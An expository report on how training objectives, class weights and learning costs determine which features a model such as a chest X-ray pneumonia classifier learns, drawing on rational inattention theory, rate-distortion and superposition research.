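# How training objectives shape what AI models learn about the world

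## Training objectives, features and the cost of learning

A training objective is the quantity that an AI model is trained to optimize. Engineers call it a loss when training lowers it and a reward when training raises it. They choose the objective, the data and the training procedure, but they don't specify in advance what the model will learn from the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, summarizes this as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The objective still strongly influences what the model learns, because the model learns a property of the data mainly to the extent that doing so improves the objective.

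Economists have long studied a similar problem in people, who cannot attend to everything and tend to learn what is worth the effort. They call the theory rational inattention, and since 2022 some of them have applied it to neural networks. Their work uses a few terms from machine learning, nearly all of which can be explained with the example of a model that estimates from a chest X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia.

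### From an X-ray to a probability

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a well-known pneumonia model of the same name. The model's input is an X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and its output is a number between 0 and 1, the probability of pneumonia. It computes this output through 121 layers of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters.

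The loss scores each answer against the label on the image. The usual choice for a model that outputs probabilities is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label. Suppose the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.8. If the label is pneumonia, the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. If the label is no pneumonia, the model gave it a probability of only 0.2, so the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61.

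Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the average loss. It takes a small batch of images (16 at a time for CheXNet) and works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. These slopes together make up the gradient. Every parameter then takes a small step downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

One pass through CheXNet's 98,637 training images takes about 6,200 such steps. (The team used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that tunes the step size for each parameter.) Each step changes the parameters using only the slope of the loss, and nothing in the procedure refers to lungs.

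A feature is a property of the input that a model can compute and use. In an X-ray, a feature might be a cloudy patch low in one lung, the outline of the heart, or the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. Researchers do not agree on what the word means. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in the space of a network's activity and parts of circuits among its possible meanings. This report uses the word in a sense close to that in *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), where a feature is a pattern in the input that a particular layer encodes.

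A representation is the internal activity from which a model computes its output. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes representations as transformed versions of the input that capture what is relevant to the task. In CheXNet, the last convolutional layer produces grids, each recording where a pattern occurs in the image, and a final layer weights them and converts the result into a probability. A distinction is a difference between two states of the world, such as infected and healthy lungs, that a model may or may not represent. If a distinction has no effect on the grids, it cannot affect CheXNet's output.

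The posterior is the probability of each outcome given what the model has learned about a case. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks much like CheXNet on X-rays from more than one hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), or about 10.3% of the two sets combined. A model that cannot tell these images apart has a posterior of 10.3% for every image. A model that has learned to recognise only the hospital has a posterior of 34.2% for Mount Sinai images and 1.2% for NIH images. If it has also learned what an infected lung looks like, its posteriors spread further towards 0 and 1.

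Recognising the hospital turns out to be easy. A network that Zech and colleagues trained for that purpose got it right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with no look at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. (AUC, or AUROC, is the chance that a random sick patient ranks above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

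### What to answer and what to learn

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Misaligned by Design* that a training objective governs both choosing, which is how a model picks an answer based on what it already knows, and learning, which is how it determines what distinctions are worth having.

Choosing is the more familiar job. Suppose that missing a pneumonia does 99 times the harm of a false alarm. The best rule, which Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, writes out for the general case, is to flag a patient when the posterior exceeds

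cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which here is 1/100. If both errors did equal harm the threshold would be 50%. The X-ray and the posterior are the same in both cases, and only the answer differs.

On the image counts that Zech and colleagues give, a model that uses no information about the image and predicts 10.3% for everyone has an average log loss of 0.331. A model that uses only the hospital, and predicts 34.2% or 1.2% accordingly, has an average log loss of 0.224, about a third lower. Gradient descent on log loss will therefore push the parameters towards using whatever in the image identifies the hospital.

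The same two models can also be scored by the harm their decisions do. If a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, neither model flags anyone. If a missed case is 99 times as harmful, both flag everyone, since even a 1.2% risk is above the 1% threshold. Distinguishing the hospitals changes no decision in either case, so it doesn't reduce harm. At 9 to 1 the threshold is 10%, and the model that doesn't distinguish the hospitals flags everyone, while the one that does flags only the patients from Mount Sinai. The images and labels are the same in all three cases, so the objective alone determines whether the distinction is worth learning.

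The training data also affect what a model learns, because the objective is an average over them. Zech and colleagues assembled some training sets in which pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals and others in which it was about ten times as common at one. Networks trained on the unequal sets did better on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from a third, in Indiana. This result would be expected if the networks had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia, though the team could not rule out other differences between the sites.

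Weighting a loss to steer a model's choices can also weaken the reward for learning. In an extreme case from Autor and colleagues, the loss counts only the errors on pneumonia images, so the best answer is a 100% chance of pneumonia for every patient, and no feature of any X-ray can improve on it. Milder weights leave something to learn, but when the same team varied the weights on real X-rays, they found that weights can steer the choice correctly and still weaken the reward for learning.

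### Why learning has a cost

Some distinctions are harder for a model to learn than others. If a model could easily learn every useful distinction, the choice of training objective would hardly matter, because engineers could adjust the answers afterwards. *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) describes this difficulty in terms of "pseudo-costs", which need not involve money or computing time. Several factors contribute to them.

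Data are finite. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. Up to a constant, the length in bits is

L(p) + N × D(p)

where L(p) is the length of a description of the model p, N is the number of examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per example that the model's imperfect predictions waste. Take some invented figures. If a rule based on the lungs needs 50,000 bits more than a rule based on the hospital, and saves 0.1 bits per image, it pays for itself only after 500,000 images. Below that the hospital wins. In experiments with coloured handwritten digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved from one feature to another in the order that this calculation predicts.

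A model's capacity is also finite. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random data, which can only be memorised, and found that GPT-type models store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could store about 450 megabytes. This is at best a rough guide to how many features an X-ray model can hold, but it shows that the limit exists and can be measured.

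Engineers also make features harder to learn through regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Zech and colleagues used weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters towards zero, so a feature survives only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinkage. They also stopped training after three passes without improvement on held-out images. Gans counts both techniques as learning costs, along with limited data and limited capacity.

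Stopping training early has a larger effect because gradient descent finds some solutions before others. The clearest result is for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) recounts that, when these networks start from small parameters, gradient descent learns the components of the data one at a time, strongest first, and the time each takes is inversely proportional to its strength. A component a tenth as strong takes about ten times as long, so a run that ends too soon never learns it. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that ordinary networks behave similarly, first learning differences between the averages of the classes, then correlations, and only later subtler statistics. The reason is less clear, though simple patterns may just be more common in the data. The order also depends on the optimiser. Spectral gradient descent, a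 simplified version of the newer optimiser Muon, learns all the components of a linear network at the same speed. The time a feature takes to learn is therefore partly due to the optimiser, which engineers can change.

### Proper losses

A loss is proper if, on average, it is lowest when the model reports its true posterior. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a higher average loss. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is squared error, the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

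If a patient's posterior probability is 20%, a report of 0.2 gives a log loss of 1.61 with probability 0.2 and 0.22 with probability 0.8, which averages 0.50. A report of 0.1 averages 0.54 and a report of 0.5 averages 0.69. Under squared error, the report of 0.2 averages 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, against 0.17 for 0.1 and 0.25 for 0.5. Both losses have the lowest average when the report equals the posterior, a property that *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) summarizes as "Honesty is the best policy". Absolute error, the unsquared gap between report and outcome, lacks this property. The report of 0.2 averages 0.32 and a report of 0 averages only 0.20, so a model trained on absolute error would minimize its average loss by reporting no risk for this patient.

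Properness concerns the report alone. Two proper losses can call for the same answer at every posterior and still reward learning differently.

### Incentives without wants

Words such as "incentive", "reward" and "worth learning" come from the study of people and are shorthand here. The incentive to learn a feature is how much the expected loss would fall if the model used that feature well. Gradient descent changes the model's parameters, and the argument holds whether or not the model wants anything.

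Under the heading "As If not As Is", Caplin and colleagues ask whether a large network's outputs match those of an imaginary agent that learns at a cost and then answers as well as it can. They take this approach because the network is too complicated to analyse from its parts. Autor and colleagues add that the network only has to behave as though it forms a posterior and then converts it into an answer. The description fails if, for example, changing the score of every image that now gets 0.3 to some other number would lower the loss, because the network is then not answering as well as it could.

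### Three failures

When a pneumonia model gives a bad answer, the trouble can lie in three places, and each needs its own repair.

A model may never have learned to distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Gans describes a network whose training led it to give both groups nearly the same score. No threshold can separate them, and anyone who has only the score must treat them alike. Fixing this requires changing what the model learns, through the objective, the data or the training.

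A model may learn a distinction without using it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) predicted a patient's sex from the representations of existing image models with an AUROC of 0.942. When they removed the part of the representation that tracks sex and retrained a simple classifier on the rest, the classifier's performance at detecting chest diseases and other findings fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict, with an AUROC of 0.774, and removing it reduced detection performance by 0.018. The removal was linear, and a small nonlinear network could still recover sex afterwards, so the result covers only what a linear classifier uses. Few people would object to a model ignoring sex here, but ignoring a learned distinction is a failure when the right answer depends on it. In that case,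 replacing the final layer may be enough to fix the model.

The model may instead have learned and used the distinction but produced misleading scores. CheXNet's loss gave pneumonia images a weight of about 0.99 and the others about 0.01, because only 1.3% of the images carried the pneumonia label. This loss is not proper, so the score that minimizes it is generally not the true probability. By the formula that Caplin and colleagues derive, that score is about 0.57 for a patient with a 1.3% risk and 0.99 for a patient at even odds. A doctor who took these scores for probabilities would greatly overestimate the risk. But each score corresponds to exactly one posterior probability, so a simple calculation recovers the true risk without retraining.

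Outputs alone do not always show which failure has occurred. Autor and colleagues define what a model has learned as the probability of each outcome given the model's output. This definition handles distorted scores well, because the distortion does not affect that probability, but it treats a distinction that is in the model's representation but not its output as never learned. Telling whether the model lacks a distinction or just doesn't output it requires examining the network's internals. Even then, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) caution in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that finding that a model encodes something does not establish that the model uses it.

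## Rational inattention: what is worth learning when information has a price

A model may have failed to learn a distinction because it had little to gain from it, or because learning it would have taken too many resources. Rational inattention weighs the gain against the resources in a single optimisation problem. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) assumes that a person's actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity, as a telephone line carries only so many bits per second. The theory was originally meant to explain why prices and spending respond so slowly to economic news. The news is free, but few people have much reason to follow it closely, so on this theory they choose how much of it to take in.

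### The problem and its solution

In the standard version, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review at length, a learner faces an unknown state x and has to give an answer y. U(y, x) is the payoff of that answer in that state. For a trained model, the payoff is minus the loss. The learner can find out anything it likes about x before answering, at a price, and chooses how likely each answer is in each state so as to

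maximise E[U(y, x)] − λ × I(x; y)

where E is an average over cases, λ is the price of a unit of information, and I(x; y) is the mutual information between the state and the answer.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Its definition rests on entropy, H(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit if the logarithm has base 2, or 0.693 nats if it is the natural logarithm. Then

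I(x; y) = H(x) − E[H(x | y)]

which is how far uncertainty about x falls, on average, once y is known. In the example of the two hospitals, knowing which one took an image lowered the average log loss by 0.107 nats, or about 0.15 bits, and this fall is the mutual information between the hospital and the pneumonia label. This is no coincidence, since the average log loss of a model that reports its true posterior is the entropy that remains.

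*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) gives a simple motivation for this measure of cost. If the learner finds things out by asking yes-or-no questions that each cost the same, and it may ask any question and asks the best ones, the total cost is proportional to mutual information. The paper also shows why the formula can include only states and answers, leaving out whatever the learner observed in between. A learner that tells two situations apart but gives the same answer in both has incurred an unnecessary cost, so at the optimum each answer goes with exactly one posterior.

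The solution has a compact form:

P(y | x) = p(y) e^(U(y, x)/λ) / Σ p(z) e^(U(z, x)/λ)

The sum runs over all possible answers z, and p(y) is how often the learner gives answer y overall. Economists call this a logit formula, here with an extra tilt towards answers that looked good before any learning. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one nothing. At a price of 1 point per nat, the learner answers correctly 73% of the time and acquires 0.16 bits. At a price of 0.5 it is right 88% of the time and acquires 0.47 bits, and at 0.25 it is right 98% of the time and acquires 0.87 bits. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on behaviour as halving the price.

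The formula also covers longer lists of answers, and even continuous ranges of answers. *A Comment on Rational Inattention with Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Engh, 2026) extends the main results to any set of choices by recasting the problem as a form of optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the least cost.

### When it pays to learn nothing

The tilt p(y) is part of the solution, and it can put all its weight on one answer. In the example with a 10.3% pneumonia rate, suppose the learner earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.5 points per nat of information. If it used both answers, the formula would require the posterior probability of pneumonia to be 88% whenever it answered "pneumonia" and 12% whenever it answered "no pneumonia". But the posteriors must average to the overall rate of 10.3%, and a weighted average of 88% and 12% can't be below 12%.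 The learner therefore does best to acquire no information and answer "no pneumonia" for everyone.

At half the price, the two posteriors spread to 98% and 2%. The overall rate now lies between them, so learning is worthwhile, and the learner flags about 9% of patients. Raising the stakes can also make learning worthwhile. If the price stays at its original 0.5 but a caught pneumonia is worth 3 points, the posteriors become 86.5% and 0.2%, and the learner flags about 12% of patients and misses only about 2% of the pneumonias. The change in payoff alone moves the learner from ignoring the lungs to studying them with some care.

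Maćkowiak and colleagues work through a similar case in which an employer decides whether to hire an applicant. If the employer's prior opinion is good or bad enough, perhaps because of the applicant's group, the employer accepts or rejects without looking further. Otherwise, the prior opinion affects the decision both directly and by changing what the employer chooses to find out. When the employer does look, the best strategy is to learn only whether the applicant is above or below the hiring bar, because the decision doesn't depend on the size of the gap. Mistakes are common when the applicant is close to the bar and become rare as the distance grows.

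So if an objective accepts only two answers, a learner has no reason to find out more about how ill somebody is than the choice between them requires. In another of the review's examples, a bank customer learns negative balances more precisely than positive ones because they pay high fees when overdrawn.

### Dividing attention among three quantities

Many models estimate numbers, and there the question becomes how precisely to learn each one. The mathematics comes from rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that deals with imperfect copies. Its central object, as Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022), in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, define it, is the rate-distortion function R(D), the smallest amount of information that keeps the average error at or below D. (The same group uses it to design reinforcement learners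 that settle for a cheaper thing to learn.) For a normally distributed quantity with variance σ² and squared error, it is

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ² / D) bits, for D up to σ²

and zero beyond that. Each halving of the error costs another half a bit, however small the error already is.

Suppose a model estimates heart size, lung volume and bone density from an X-ray. Assume for simplicity that the three are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The loss is the sum of their squared errors, weighted by 8, 2 and 0.25. With no information, the best estimate of each is its average, and the expected loss is 8 + 2 + 0.25 = 10.25.

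Information about a quantity reduces its error more slowly as the error shrinks. At a remaining error of D, a little extra information lowers the weighted loss at a rate of 2 × weight × D per nat. The learner keeps buying until this rate has fallen to the price λ, so

remaining error = θ / weight, where θ = λ/2

unless that exceeds the variance, in which case the learner buys nothing and the error stays at the variance. Take θ = 0.5, a price of 1 per nat. The remaining error is 0.0625 for heart size, which takes 2 bits, and 0.25 for lung volume, which takes 1 bit. For bone density the formula gives an error of 2, above the variance, so it receives no bits. The very first scrap of information about bone density would lower the loss at a rate of only 0.5 per nat, half of what it costs.

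Errors about bone density have a weight of 0.25 in this loss, so a learner with free information would remove them. At the current price of information, the model ignores bone density entirely. Doubling the weight to 0.5 would change nothing, because learning about bone density reduces the loss by more than the price of the information only when the weight is above 0.5. Someone who raised the weight a little, saw no improvement and concluded that the model could not learn bone density would be wrong.

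If the weight on bone density rises to 1, the outcome depends on whether the price of information or its total amount is fixed. With a fixed price, the learner trades lower loss against a learning cost, which is called costly learning. With a fixed total, the learner picks the best option from a fixed feasible set, which is called capacity-constrained learning.

| | Heart size | Lung volume | Bone density | Total bits |
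|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone density weight 0.25, θ = 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Bone density weight 1, θ still 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Bone density weight 1, total fixed at 3 bits | 1.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 3 |

At a fixed price per bit, the model learns an extra half bit about bone density and its other estimates stay the same. If the total number of bits is fixed instead, the extra bits for bone density must come from the other estimates, so θ rises to about 0.63 and the errors on heart size and lung volume both grow by about a quarter, even though their weights haven't changed.

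For any one set of weights, a fixed capacity and a fixed price for information are interchangeable. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (Bhandari, 2026) describes the price as the multiplier on the capacity constraint, so every fixed capacity has a price that leads to the same allocation. The two versions lead to different allocations only when the problem changes. Maćkowiak and colleagues give the example of investors who follow two unrelated markets. When one market becomes more volatile, investors with a fixed capacity shift their attention to it and neglect the other, where uncertainty rises and asset prices fall. If the investors had faced a fixed price for information instead, the other market would have been unaffected.

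Engineers call the rule behind the table reverse water-filling. It multiplies each quantity's variance by its weight and compares the product with a common water level, here θ. Quantities below that level receive no bits. Variance therefore counts as much as weight, and a quantity that hardly ever varies can go unlearned even if errors about it matter a lot. The theory uses the same logic to explain why firms change individual prices often while the general price level responds slowly. In the pricing model the review describes, firm-specific conditions have to be about ten times as volatile as the whole economy for the model to match the data, and firms give those conditions nearly all their attention.

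This arithmetic works only with squared error and normal distributions. Sims (2005), in *Rational Inattention*, points out that researchers had often assumed normally distributed uncertainty in problems where it is not optimal. With other losses, the best errors can have very different distributions, and a learner may even use only a few answers when it could choose from a continuous range. The review mentions a firm that could charge any price but alternates between a regular price and a sale price.

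### Learning combinations

So far the three quantities have been given in advance. In the pure theory, the learner also chooses what to measure, based on its objective. If a manager sets one price, and the ideal price is a weighted sum of two market conditions, the manager should track the sum without learning the two conditions separately.

Maćkowiak and colleagues consider a manager who sets the prices y₁ and y₂ of two products. The ideal prices depend on shocks x₁ and x₂, and a penalty b × y₁ × y₂ links the two prices. The problem splits into two independent ones, about the sum x₁ + x₂ and about the difference x₁ − x₂. If b = 1, a fully informed manager responds three times as strongly to the difference as to the sum. When information is expensive enough, the manager learns only about the difference, so the two prices always move in opposite directions.

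For a neural network, this would mean that the properties worth representing may not be the ones people have names for. A network trained to predict a single risk score might represent the sum of several medical conditions without representing any of them separately. An engineer who looked inside the network for one of the conditions would find at best a weak trace of it, even though the network was using its capacity well.

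### Do networks ration capacity this way?

A network's representations are limited by their number of dimensions rather than by an explicit budget in bits. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues studied how small networks divide up these dimensions. They trained networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. The loss was squared error with a separate weight for each feature, like the weights on heart size and bone density above.

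In their simplest demonstration, a network had to compress five features into two numbers. When every feature was always present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. This resembles the neglect of bone density. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four features as two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions by letting them overlap is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other when they occur together, but rare features seldom do, and the network can filter out much of the remaining noise.

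Scherlis and colleagues made the comparison with economics closer in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, also from 2022. They assigned every feature a capacity, the fraction of a dimension it takes up:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

W_i is the direction that represents feature i, and the dot product measures how much two directions overlap. A feature that overlaps with no others has a capacity of 1. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 in the opposite pairs and 0.4 in a regular pentagon, so in both cases the total is 2, the number of dimensions available. In the toy model that Scherlis and colleagues solved, the most important features each get a whole dimension, less important ones share, and the least important get nothing. A little extra capacity would lower the loss equally for any of the features that share, just as the three quantities in the example above have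 equal marginal returns.

The resemblance has limits. A dimension is a different resource from a bit, since a single real number can in principle carry any amount of information. The toy networks have too few dimensions to keep all their features from interfering, but they can fit more features when each one is rarely active, whereas reverse water-filling gives less capacity to a quantity that seldom varies from its average. Both resources also differ from the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. That figure is an estimate of how much of its training data a model can store, and we can infer little from it about how much of a new input reaches the output.

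Larger models may also drop fewer features than the dense toy networks did. Liu, Liu and Gore treated the tokens in a language model's vocabulary as features in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), and found that open models represent them in strong superposition. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, as expected if features overlap. If other features behave the same way, a shortage of capacity in a language model would mostly cause interference spread over many features, and fewer features would be missing entirely. But tokens are an easy case, because each one is a possible answer under the training objective. A model could still drop a distinction that isn't itself a possible answer and affects the loss only slightly.

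Another way to look for rationing is to reduce a model's capacity. A model that rations should first drop whatever contributes least to the loss. In the three-quantity example, the weights are 8 for heart size, 2 for lung volume and 1 for bone density. At 3 bits, all three quantities get some of the bits. At 2 bits, heart size gets 1.5, lung volume gets 0.5 and bone density gets nothing. At 1 bit, heart size gets the whole bit.

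Pruning, which removes a large share of a network's weights to make it smaller, offers a rough test of the theory. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker et al., 2019) compared groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers. Overall accuracy changed little, even after most of the weights were removed, but the damage was concentrated in a small set of images and classes. In follow-up work on photographs of celebrities, Hooker and other colleagues found that pruning did disproportionate harm to groups that were rare in the training data. Blond men, for instance, make up less than 1% of the training images. Because the loss is an average over images, a feature that helps only with blond men counts for little, and the theory predicts that a smaller network will lose it early.

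I would be too quick, though, to read this as reverse water-filling at work.

Many of the images that the pruned networks got wrong were blurred, mislabelled or otherwise difficult for people too, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to separate. Common pruning methods are also a crude way to choose what information to discard, because they delete the weights closest to zero.

### Is mutual information the right cost?

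Mutual information depends on how much the learner finds out, regardless of how hard that was. Maćkowiak and colleagues illustrate the problem with experiments in which people judge the number of balls. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, yet a correct answer gives 1 bit in both cases if the two possibilities are equally likely. The formula fits better when someone can simply ask which number is correct. In another experiment they cite, people made more errors when a signal appeared in an unusual place, although under an entropy cost the place should have made no difference.

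Like the people counting balls, networks have to work to extract information, in their case from pixels or text, and some features are far easier to extract than others. Recognising the hospital and recognising an infected lung might provide the same number of bits about pneumonia but require very different amounts of data and training time. The description lengths that Marty and colleagues use capture part of this difference because they count the complexity of the rule that produces an answer, whereas mutual information counts only what the answer reveals.

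Some predictions hold even when the cost function changes. As the review notes, higher stakes lead to more learning under most reasonable costs, while the logit formula requires mutual information. The prediction that a model will ignore something completely holds under some other cost functions, but not all. Under mutual information, even the first bit of knowledge about bone density has a positive marginal cost, so a model can learn nothing about it when its weight is small. If the marginal cost started near zero and rose from there, the model would learn a little about everything.

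Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, derive tests that a learner's pattern of mistakes must pass if any cost function for information can explain it, so they don't have to choose one. The first is that, as with the images scored 0.3, replacing every instance of one answer with another would not raise the payoff. The second is that the learner would not do better in total by using what it learned under payoff A to answer under payoff B, and vice versa. This swap would leave the total cost of information unchanged, whatever the cost function, so a learner that weighed costs against benefits would already have made it if it helped. Caplin and colleagues have since applied this approach to trained networks.

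### Gradient descent and the best allocation

Even with the right penalty on information, training might not find the best allocation. Leibfried and Braun (2016) show why in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Feedforward Neural Networks*. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm is an exact method that starts with a guess at how often the learner gives each answer, applies the logit formula, recomputes the frequencies and repeats. It reaches the global optimum as long as the initial guess gives every answer some probability. But it has to store a probability for every answer to every possible input, which is infeasible for images.

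Leibfried and Braun therefore added the penalty on information to a network's training objective and used gradient steps. In one version, the objective penalized each artificial neuron when its activity on a given input departed from its average activity, so varying with the input was worthwhile only if it improved performance enough to outweigh the penalty. On handwritten digits, the penalty reduced overfitting and gave results competitive with dropout, a standard technique that switches off random neurons during training. This shows that a network can learn under an explicit penalty on information, but not whether ordinary training behaves as if it included one.

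There are reasons to doubt that rational inattention describes how networks learn. Its objective has a single peak when the learner can adjust every answer probability directly, but a network can adjust them only through its parameters, and as a function of those parameters the objective may have many peaks and long flat stretches. What a network has learned when training stops also depends partly on the order in which gradient descent learned it. The price of information is also hard to define for a network. In plain gradient descent, doubling the loss has the same effect as doubling the step size, and it makes learning more worthwhile in the economists' sense only relative to something that stays fixed, such as weight decay.

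The theory's defenders have never claimed that people solve the problem explicitly. Maćkowiak and colleagues expect it to work best for repeated decisions, where people can gradually learn a good strategy from experience, and less well for new ones, such as how to react when a car ahead suddenly spins out of control. A network that has seen its training set many times is closer to the repeated case. Its training data then serve as the prior, and Maćkowiak and colleagues warn that a wrong prior does extra damage under rational inattention because it distorts what the learner pays attention to as well as what it concludes. If bone density hardly varied among the patients in the training set, a model could reasonably have learned nothing about it, and would then have no knowledge of it to use at a hospital where it varied a great deal.

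## How the shape of a loss sets the reward for learning

The resources a network needs to learn a piece of information are hard to define, but the value of that information follows from the loss. When the outcome is yes or no, a single curve gives the value of anything a model could learn about it. Class weighting changes this curve's shape, so it changes what is worth learning as well as the model's outputs.

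### Bayes risk

Suppose a model has learned enough about a patient to put the probability of pneumonia at q. The Bayes risk H(q) is the lowest expected loss it can achieve with that knowledge. Under a proper loss the model achieves it by reporting q itself. For three common losses,

log loss: H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

squared error: H(q) = q(1 − q)

zero-one loss: H(q) = min(q, 1 − q)

Zero-one loss counts 1 for a wrong yes-or-no answer and 0 for a right one. All three curves are zero at q = 0 and q = 1, where the answer is certain, and highest at q = 0.5. The curves for log loss and squared error are rounded, while the curve for zero-one loss rises and falls in straight lines.

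Learning splits the patients into groups with posteriors above and below the base rate, or prior. The value of the information is the resulting fall in Bayes risk:

value = H(prior) − E[H(posterior)]

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this quantity to the statistician Morris DeGroot, who introduced it in 1962. It is never negative, because the Bayes risk of a proper loss is concave: a straight line between two points on the curve never passes above the curve. When learning splits patients into two groups, the average Bayes risk afterwards lies on such a line, and the Bayes risk beforehand lies on the curve above it. The more the curve bends, the wider the gap. If the posteriors stay close to the prior,

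value ≈ ½ × curvature × variance of the posteriors

where the curvature is −H″, minus the second derivative of the Bayes risk at the prior. Where the curve is straight, sharper posteriors are worth nothing.

In the two-hospital example, the value is 0.107 under log loss, 0.022 under squared error, and 0 under zero-one loss, because both groups stay below 50%.

This value can also be divided between the two groups. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on the mathematics of forecasting, does this with the Bregman divergence, the vertical gap at the new belief between the curve and its tangent at the old belief. Under log loss, moving from 10.3% to 34.2% is worth 0.207, and moving from 10.3% to 1.2% is worth 0.070. About 28% of the images come from the first hospital and 72% from the second, so the weighted average is again 0.107.

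### Log loss, squared error and zero-one loss

The curvature of squared error is 2 at every posterior, so the value of information equals the variance of the posteriors. The curvature of log loss at posterior q is 1/(q(1 − q)), which is 4 when q is 50% and about 101 when q is 1%.

The choice between log loss and squared error matters most for rare conditions. Suppose a model learns to divide patients into two equal groups with risks of 40% and 60%. This distinction lowers log loss by 0.020 and squared error by 0.010, a twofold difference. If the risks are 1% and 3%, it lowers log loss by 0.0027 and squared error by 0.0001, a difference of about 27-fold. Training on squared error therefore gives a model much less reward for sorting low-risk patients.

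If q is a patient's probability of pneumonia, the Bayes risk under zero-one loss is min(q, 1 − q), a tent-shaped curve with all its curvature at the tip, where q is 50%. Distinguishing patients at 10% from patients at 40% doesn't reduce the expected loss, since the best prediction for both is "no pneumonia". Distinguishing equal-sized groups at 40% and 60% reduces it by 0.1, because the error rate falls from 50% to 40%. Weighting the errors unequally moves the tip. If a miss has a loss of 99 and a false alarm has a loss of 1, the Bayes risk is min(99q, 1 − q), which peaks at 1%, so information has value only if it moves some patients across 1%.

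A result in *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) connects the three. Any proper loss that is zero for perfect predictions is a weighted mixture of threshold losses like these, one for every possible threshold, and the weight on each threshold is the curvature there. The mixture is like a crowd of doctors, each with a threshold set by how they trade off misses and false alarms. Information about a patient is useful to the doctors whose decision it changes, and the curvature at q is how heavily the loss counts doctors whose threshold is q. Squared error counts all thresholds equally, while log loss counts those near 1% about 25 times as heavily as those near 50%.

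Economists have studied which proper scoring rule, the equivalent of a proper loss, gives paid human forecasters the strongest reason to learn. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) reviews this work and extends part of it to forecasters who dislike risk. In the case closest to the paper's own, the forecaster chooses whether to acquire one particular piece of information, and every payment must lie between 0 and 1. The best rule then corresponds to a tent with its tip at the prior. The 9-to-1 penalties in the hospital example come close to this, because they put the threshold at 10% and the prior is 10.3%.

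A tent at the prior would be a poor training loss. It rewards learning which side of the prior a patient's risk is on, but not distinguishing a 40% risk from an 80% one. Gradient descent also can't use it directly, because a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no answers, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) finds that the quadratic and log rules are each best in different scenarios, so no smooth loss is best in every scenario.

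### What class weights do to the curve

Class-weighted log loss is −w₁ ln p for an image with pneumonia and −w₀ ln(1 − p) for one without, where p is the model's report. At posterior q the expected loss is

−w₁ q ln p − w₀ (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Setting its slope to zero gives the best report:

p = w₁q / (w₁q + w₀(1 − q))

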